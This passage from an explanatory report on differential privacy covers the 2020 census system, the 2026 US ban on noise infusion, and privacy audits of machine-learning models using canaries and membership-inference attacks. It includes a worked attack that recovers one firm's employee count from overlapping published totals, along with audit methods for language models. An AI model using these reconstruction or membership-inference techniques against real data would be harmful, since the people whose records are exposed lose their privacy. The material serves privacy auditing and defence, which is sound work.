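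These corrections are post-processing and don't weaken the DP guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover the numbers the Bureau published without noise, including each state's population, which determines its number of seats in Congress.

The redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts, had an ε of 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing, for a total of 19.61 at a δ of one in ten billion. The Bureau had used totals of 4.5 and 12.2 in trial versions and raised the figure after users complained about accuracy. On its own, an ε of 19.61 lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of about 330 million, although the system's full trade-off curve gives a much tighter bound.

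Even with this budget, the noise adds up when a release has so many numbers. Each block has 2,016 possible combinations of race, ethnicity, adult or child, and living arrangement. Blocks received about 4% of the budget for data about people, which requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.1 on the count for each combination. Adding up all 2,016 noisy counts would give a block's population an error of about 140, when a typical block has a few dozen residents. Forcing the counts to be non-negative and to match the more accurate totals for larger areas removes most of this error.

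The Bureau tested the final settings on 2010 data. In block groups of about 450 to 500 people, the share belonging to the largest racial or ethnic group was within five percentage points of the earlier published figure at least 95% of the time. Towns of about 200 to 250 people met the same standard. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks rather than rely on single ones.

In an independent evaluation, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), Kenny, McCartan and colleagues found the noisy counts too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. After the corrections, the data was about as accurate as swapped data. The errors from both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but could be substantial in places with few people.

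### Complaints about errors that people could see

Many states and civil rights groups argued that the new system damaged the data, particularly for minorities. An earlier study by Kenny and colleagues supported their argument, finding that the trial version with an ε of 12.2 tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. The published data also contained oddities such as blocks with children but no adults.

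Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the system. The plaintiffs eventually dropped the case, and states drew their maps from the noisy data, NPR reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Connecticut Public, 2026).

In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines argues that the Bureau chose DP because, of the options that stopped reconstruction, it kept the statistics most useful. He accepts that the numbers became less accurate than in 2010, but adds that the errors became much easier to see. Kenny and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of accuracy was small overall. But the populations of single blocks, which swapping had left exact, did become less accurate, and they matter a great deal to people who draw voting districts.

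The Bureau had kept its swapping rate secret, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much error swapping added. Mistakes in its confidentiality methods could also go unnoticed for years. In 2010 Alexander, Davern and Stevenson found that one such mistake had distorted the ages and sexes of people aged 65 and over in several of the Bureau's public samples. For the 2020 system, the Bureau published the code and later the noisy counts, so researchers could study the errors.

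Noise was also far from the largest error in the census. The Bureau added no noise to Florida's total population count, but it estimated from a follow-up survey that the count had missed about 3.48% of the state's population, or roughly three quarters of a million people.

### The order of June 2026

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) took effect on 4 June. It applies only to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening, such as rounding counts or grouping ages into ranges, the preferred way to protect confidentiality. The agencies may use suppression (withholding a number) only as a last resort, and they may not use noise infusion at all.

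The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* interprets this to include swapping and synthetic data, so the ban covers the 1990 method as well as the 2020 one. There are exceptions. For example, Hart (2026) explains in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, but not as the final protection for something it publishes.

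The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) adds that probabilistic rounding is still allowed, although Hart notes that the Bureau can't use it for the 2030 census. When rounding to multiples of 5, this method publishes a count of 12 as 10 with probability 0.6 and as 15 with probability 0.4. This amounts to adding −2 or 3 at random, so it seems to be noise too. It protects privacy much less than DP does. A count of 11 is published as 15 with probability 0.2, but a count of 10 is always published as 10, so a published 15 proves that the count wasn't 10. In DP terms, δ is at least 0.2.

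The Department's stated reason is accuracy. A spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but didn't respond when asked for examples. Bureau leaders also argued at a statistics conference in August that users can see coarsening and suppression more easily than noise. This is a fair criticism of swapping, but with DP users can at least know how much noise to expect, while they learn very little from a missing number.

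Accuracy also depends on which number someone needs. Suppose three small counties have 12, 45 and 93 children with asthma. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 would usually leave each count within 6 of the true number. If the Bureau published only the combined total of 150, that total would be exact, but someone planning a clinic in the first county might assume it had 50 children with asthma instead of 12.

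The order's critics include people who share some of its aims. Nathan Goldschlag, who worked at the Bureau for nearly 17 years, writes in the Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data* that statistical agencies often protect confidentiality more than they need to. In 2022 the Bureau proposed withholding more detail from a major employment survey, but dropped the plan when users objected. Goldschlag thinks policymakers can reasonably push for more and better data, but he expects this ban to produce less. Hart argues that Bureau staff presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk. That seems right, but it supports letting accountable officials choose ε, and they could choose a larger value without banning noise.

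Dwork (2026) objects more strongly in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers also signed. They write that the order returns the Bureau to methods from the early 1970s, which worked for national totals but failed for detailed local data. They also accuse the Department of acting for political reasons and skipping legally required procedures. As evidence of the motive, they cite a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, that DP would make it impossible to work out individuals' citizenship status from a census that asked about it. Dwork and her colleagues reply that the law requires the Bureau to hide this kind of information.

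### Recovering one firm's figure

Coarsening can fail even when every published total covers at least two firms. Goldschlag gives the example of a county with two breweries. If the Bureau publishes their combined number of employees, each owner can subtract their own and learn the other's.

Dwork and her colleagues extend this example to an attacker who owns neither. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose the North Bend brewery has 40 employees and the North Bend bottler has 12, while the South Bend brewery has 25 and the South Bend bottler has 18. The Bureau publishes only the five totals in the table, not the figures for individual firms.

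| Total | Exact | Rounded to the nearest 5 | With noise on each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both North Bend firms | 52 | 50 | 54 |
| B: both South Bend firms | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| C: both breweries | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| D: both bottlers | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| E: both publicly owned firms | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacker's figure for the North Bend brewery | 40 | 40 | 43 |

The attacker adds C and E, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting B removes the South Bend firms, so

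North Bend brewery = (C + E − B)/2 = (65 + 58 − 43)/2 = 40

The other three figures follow by subtraction. The first four totals were fairly safe until the Bureau published total E, because without it the brewery could have had anywhere from 22 to 52 employees.

Rounding hardly helps. Each rounded total is within 2 of the truth, so the attacker's answer is within 3, and here it happens to be exactly right. The Bureau could round more heavily or drop total E, but it would have to check every new table against everything it had already published, which is very difficult with thousands of overlapping tables.

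The last column shows the older kind of noise that Goldschlag describes, which the Bureau has used in its County Business Patterns data. This method multiplies each firm's figure by a random number close to 1 before adding anything up. Here the four firms become 43, 11, 27 and 17. All the totals are still roughly right, but however the attacker combines them, he recovers 43 rather than 40.

The attacker still learns the brewery's approximate size, so this isn't differential privacy. A DP guarantee for each firm would be impractical. If firms could have up to 50 employees, Laplace noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 71 on a single total, more than any total in the table. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) explains that business data is a special problem because the unusual records belong to large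 companies, the ones economists most need to study. The ban therefore also removes a method that worked where DP is hard to use.

### What has changed so far

According to Hart, Bureau leaders told the August conference that the order won't end any statistical product. The table lists the changes he and the Bureau describe.

| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| Data already published, including the 2020 census | None |
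| American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey | Gradual change, with the first fully compliant five-year file expected in 2029 |
| 2030 census | Trial data for public comment from mid-2027, with decisions in 2028 |
| Job statistics based on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues until about a dozen states revise agreements that require it |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
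| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |

However, a product can continue with much less data in it. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to census data processing methods threatens health policy research* (2026) cites a Bureau simulation of one set of those job statistics, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which found that only 10% of the data now published could appear without noise. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR that the Bureau might have to stop publishing some data for counties with only a couple of hundred people.

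The 2030 redistricting data is probably the hardest problem. Before the order, the Bureau was comparing ten ways to protect block populations, including rounding, suppression, three kinds of swapping and synthetic data, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. The order rules out several of these. Abowd, who has since left the Bureau, told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail and that most political mapmakers would find the result unusable.

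The Bureau's leaders say they haven't changed their interpretation of the confidentiality law, and that reconstruction and re-identification are still unacceptable. But Hart notes that they haven't explained how they will measure those risks without DP's accounting. Until they do, outsiders can't judge whether a coarsened table is safe.

The courts have not settled whether DP was lawful. In September 2025 two Florida Republican groups and some of their officers sued to overturn the 2020 census results, objecting to DP and to the Bureau's use of imputation, which fills in missing people statistically. A federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. They then filed a new complaint challenging only imputation. In July the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed that too, in *University of South Florida College Republicans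 v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), because it was too late and because the plaintiffs hadn't shown an injury the court could remedy.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Trump administration asked the justices to uphold the dismissal, despite its own ban on noise. The appeal was still pending in mid-October, according to *NRF-Supported Voters Call on SCOTUS to Reject Conservative Legal Effort* (Pedroso, 2026). The appeal concerns only imputation, so even a win for the plaintiffs might not affect DP.

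A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the census may also change. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed leaving out noncitizens without green cards and dropping the questions on race and ethnicity, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Tables without race and ethnicity would reveal less about each person. But if the Bureau counted only citizens and green card holders, a block's exact population could show a neighbour, landlord or official that the Bureau had left out a particular household, suggesting that its members had neither status.

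## Testing a release before it is published

Testing a release shows only whether the attacks someone tried worked, whereas a proof of differential privacy limits every attack, including ones nobody has invented. NeuraCrypt's developers attacked their own scheme without success, but another team broke it about two months later.

A publisher who has a proof that a release is differentially private should still test the release, because the proof covers the algorithm and the program that produced the release may not implement it correctly. A privacy audit is an attack that the publisher runs, or pays someone to run, to measure how much a release leaks. The proof puts an upper limit on ε and the audit puts a lower limit on it. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof or the code is wrong. Otherwise, the true ε could be anywhere between them.

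### Turning hits and false alarms into an epsilon

In the older kind of audit, the auditor trains many models with a canary in the data and many without it. A canary is a record made to be easy to detect, such as a healthy chest X-ray with the label "tumour". The auditor attacks every model and rearranges the limit that DP puts on true and false positives:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

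Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this to check backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its published code trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. They trained 100,000 models on the standard digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled canary. They guessed that a model had seen the canary whenever its error on it was below a threshold. This guess was right for 4,922 models and wrong for 174.

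The ratio of those rates is about 28, which would make ε about 3.3, but luck could have inflated the ratio. For example, an auditor with one hit and no false alarms would divide by zero and conclude that ε was infinite. Tramèr and colleagues therefore replaced the measured rates with cautious estimates, a true positive rate of 4.491% and a false positive rate of 0.274%. These give an ε above 2.79, with less than a one in ten billion chance that luck explains the result. The claimed ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.23, so the claim was false.

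The auditors had picked the threshold using 2,000 other models, which they then discarded. Using separate models matters because the usual confidence interval is not valid if the auditor picks the threshold after seeing the scores, as *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains.

Training a thousand models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. This takes about eight hours on one chip for a small digit classifier, but training a large language model a thousand times to check its ε is impractical.

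### Auditing with one training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many models with many canaries. The hospital could use their method like this:

1. Make 1,000 mislabelled X-rays and flip a coin for each. Add the ones that land heads to the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary by how much training reduced the model's error on it.
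4. Guess that the 250 canaries with the highest scores were in the data and the 250 with the lowest scores were not. Make no guess about the other 500.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Under pure DP, the probability of guessing one of these coin flips correctly is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 73% at ε = 1. All 500 guesses depend on the same model, so they aren't independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the attacker is still no more likely to reach any given score than someone making 500 independent guesses, each with this maximum probability of being right.

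Suppose the hospital gets 400 of the 500 guesses right. If ε were 1.2, each guess would have at most a 77% chance of being right, and the chance of 400 or more correct guesses would be at most about 5%. Ignoring δ, the hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.2. This result refutes a claimed ε of 1 but is consistent with a claimed ε of 2 or 8.

The number of guesses also limits what an audit can find. If all 500 guesses were right, the hospital could show only that ε was at least 5.1. Refuting a claimed ε of 8 would take nearly 9,000 guesses, all of them correct. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports a small audit, with 100 guesses, of an algorithm with a claimed ε of 4. As a check, the researchers also audited a broken version that added no noise. Every guess was right, but the audit still couldn't reject ε = 4, because an algorithm that satisfies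 ε = 4 could produce that result about 17% of the time. A publisher who reports that a release passed an audit should therefore also report the largest ε the audit could have detected.

Steinke and colleagues tried their method on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. They used 5,000 canaries and let the auditor see every training step.

| Proved ε | Lower limit from the audit |
|---|---|
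| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries reduced accuracy at ε = 8 from 78% to 76%. The lower limits were much weaker when the auditor saw only the finished model, especially if most of the training data was ordinary images. Adding more canaries didn't always help, because a model can memorise only a limited number of them.

The method itself causes part of the gap. Steinke and colleagues simulated a procedure that adds Gaussian noise to each of 100,000 coin flips, with an exact ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best result was 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, which shows only that ε is at least 2.675. Their theorem has to allow for algorithms that occasionally expose many records at once, which DP-SGD probably doesn't do. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses this difference by proving that canary scores under DP-SGD roughly follow a bell curve. For some other algorithms, the gap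 seems to remain however many canaries the auditor uses, according to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025).

### Auditing language models and synthetic text

*How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that simple attacks based on a model's error often fail on large language models. An audit of such a model therefore depends heavily on good canaries. If the hospital publishes only synthetic text, the auditor also has to find traces of the canaries in that text.

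In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on film reviews and on news stories without DP, then used it to generate synthetic reviews and stories. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text could distinguish records in the training data from other records with an AUC of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news, where guessing scores 0.5. A canary had to appear eight times as often in the training data for an attack using the synthetic text to work as well as one using the model.

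Strange strings of words make good canaries for auditing a model, because the model memorises them. But a model asked for a film review rarely writes anything like them, so an audit using them would make the synthetic reviews look safer than they are. Meeus and colleagues got better results from canaries that begin like a normal review and end strangely.

Google researchers improved on this in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model invent emails from an energy company, with its randomness turned up so that the emails were unusual but mostly readable. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails plus 3,000 of these canaries, each repeated ten times, and held out another 3,000 for comparison. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100,000 synthetic emails. To audit those, the researchers trained a fresh copy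 of Gemma on them and attacked the copy.

The attack works because a canary can slightly change the wording of many synthetic emails without appearing in any of them, and training on all of them adds up these changes. It was far stronger than an earlier attack that counted pairs of neighbouring words. It could also complete the text of some canaries, although the copy was trained only on synthetic emails. Keeping the fine-tuned model secret still gave considerable protection, since attacks on that model directly worked much better.

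None of those models used DP. Mitchell and colleagues also trained the smaller Gemma 3 1B with a tiny amount of DP noise and measured the leak with μ, the privacy parameter for Gaussian noise. They proved that μ was at most about 13,000, or about 570 under a more realistic assumption about how often training used each email. Both bounds are far too large to guarantee anything. With the new canaries, the audit measured a μ above 1.35, enough for an attacker to identify 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. Every older kind of canary gave a μ below that level, so an auditor who relied on them might have declared the model safe.

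The gap between 1.35 and 13,000 doesn't show that the proof overestimates the privacy loss by that factor, because with 3,000 canaries in each group, this audit would have reported a μ of only 7.17 even for an attacker who was never wrong. Better canaries also keep raising the measured values. For images, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts canaries pixel by pixel to make them easier to detect.

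### Errors in the code

The code for backpropagation clipping wrongly divided the sensitivity by the batch size of 4,096, which an earlier step had already accounted for, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Its developers confirmed the error and began adding the missing noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Two of them, Joseph Near and David Darais, later co-wrote NIST's guide to judging DP claims, so even experts make this kind of mistake. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar bugs in other software.

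PATE-GAN, a popular generator of synthetic tables, is supposed to divide the private records among several "teacher" models, have them vote on whether each generated record looks real, and add noise to the votes. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) attacked six public versions, three of them released by some of PATE-GAN's original developers, and found that all six leaked more than their stated ε allowed.

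Ganev and colleagues then read the code and found 19 privacy violations. Two versions had no teachers, so a single model had access to all the private data, and the code did not track the privacy loss. Four versions took details such as the range of each column directly from the private records. If a hospital's oldest patient was 104, synthetic data made this way could reveal that age.

A failed audit shows that something is wrong but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes a way to locate the error. The tester runs the program on one dataset and records every noisy result, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset using the recorded results in place of new ones. Later steps should depend only on those results, so any difference in these steps between the two runs means that private data has bypassed the noise. The tester can also check whether the input to each noisy step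 changed by more than the sensitivity declared in the code. The method found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, but it checks only the pairs of datasets that the tester tries.

An attack with canaries can easily miss errors in sampling, such as shuffling the data when the accounting assumes independent batches. If the hospital draws 20 independent batches of about 1,000 X-rays, each X-ray has a 36% chance of being in none of them. If it shuffles the X-rays and divides them into 20 batches, each X-ray is in exactly one, so the attacker is less uncertain.

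Rounding can also void a guarantee. Proofs for Laplace and Gaussian noise assume that the noise can take any value, but computers store numbers with limited precision. As an exaggerated example, suppose a noise generator could produce only multiples of 0.3. A released value of 811.3 could then come from a true count of 811 but not from 812, which would need noise of -0.7. Anyone trying to tell those two counts apart could do so, however large the noise was.

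Real rounding errors are far smaller and less regular, but an attacker who sees every digit may be able to exploit them. Ganev and colleagues cite work that found such flaws in MST and AIM, which generate synthetic tables from noisy counts. A publisher can avoid the problem for counts by adding whole-number noise, as the Census Bureau did, and drawing it with exact arithmetic. The random numbers must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who can reproduce the noise can subtract it.

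### Judging defences that have no proof

Many developers of privacy defences offer test results instead of a proof. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that the usual tests can miss a complete loss of privacy for one person, because they average over everyone tested. It gives the example of a "defence" that publishes only whether a certain person is in the data. That person has no privacy, but if the test covers 50,000 people, the attacker's overall true positive rate is at most 1/50,000 above the false positive rate, so the defence passes easily. Similarity scores for synthetic data have the same weakness.

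Ordinary models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained without a defence on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack identified 4% of all the training images, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The exposed images tended to be mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. In hospital data, the exposed records might be X-rays of patients with a wrong diagnosis or a rare disease.

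They then retested five defences, using 500 canaries and training 64 models for each. They chose canaries to suit each defence and adapted the attack where necessary. The table shows three of the results, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | Why it might protect people | Canaries that exposed it | Canaries identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFKD | The final model trains only on synthetic images | Mislabelled images | 72% |
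| Self-supervised learning | Most of the training ignores labels | Images from a different collection | Up to 65% |
| SELENA | The final model copies answers from models that never saw the image | Mislabelled images, each with a duplicate | 53% |

DFKD had looked like one of the most private defences in the ordinary test. SELENA had a partial proof that an attacker learns nothing about an image by querying the earlier models on that image alone. The proof did not cover near-duplicates, which can carry information about the image into the final model. Any hospital that X-rays the same patients repeatedly will have many near-duplicates.

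HAMP, another of the five, hides the model's confidence in its answers. The standard attack relies on that confidence and identified only 2.1% of ordinary images. An attack that used only the model's answers for slightly altered copies of each image identified almost three times as many.

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues trained models with DP-SGD, using so little noise that the privacy guarantee was worthless. At 88% accuracy, with an ε above 3,000, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five defences, which was slightly less accurate. At 91% accuracy, ε was above 100 million, and the defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD.

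DFKD and SELENA were a little more accurate than that, at 92% to 93%. DP-SGD also stopped giving reasonable protection when Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to about 92%. Perhaps no method can protect unusual images at that accuracy without public data, because a model may have to memorise rare examples to recognise others like them.

All these tests used one collection of small photographs, and DP-SGD at an ε of 100 million also lacks a useful proof of privacy. A better attack could change the ranking. But given these results, anyone offering a heuristic defence should have to show that it protects the most exposed records better than DP-SGD does at the same accuracy.

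Later defences need the same scrutiny. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a filter that removed about 75% of 500 mislabelled canaries from the training data and substantially lowered the ε measured in a one-run audit. By Aerni and colleagues' standard, an auditor should also try canaries designed to get past the filter, since some patients' unusual X-rays will get past it too.

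### A checklist for published guarantees

Near and colleagues published the final version of NIST's guide in March 2025. It uses a "differential privacy pyramid" to set out the factors to consider, and describes "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. The questions below apply that approach to VaultGemma.

| Question | Answer for VaultGemma |
|---|---|
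| What is the unit of privacy? | A sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person |
| What are ε and δ? | At most 2 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but ε is 10 for someone with five sequences |
| How do neighbouring datasets differ? | One has a blank in place of a sequence, so replacing one sequence with another can double ε |
| Who sees the raw data? | Google, and DP doesn't protect the data from Google or from a break-in there |
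| What else has the publisher released from the same data? | Gemma 2, which Google trained without DP |
| Does the code do what the proof assumes? | Google reports that its accounting matches how it draws batches, but nobody can confirm this from the weights |
| What have attacks found? | No memorised text in about a million samples, but that test gives no lower limit on ε |

The answer about Gemma 2 is the most damaging, because VaultGemma's guarantee limits only what VaultGemma adds to an attacker's knowledge, and the attacker may already have learned the same text from Gemma 2. The hospital would make the same mistake if it published a DP model after releasing an ordinary one trained on the same X-rays.

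Google could fill the gap in the last row by adding a few thousand canary sequences to a future model's training data. They would make little difference among 12.7 billion sequences, and the audit would need no extra training run. If the auditors made 24 guesses and all were right, they would refute an ε of 2 with 95% confidence.
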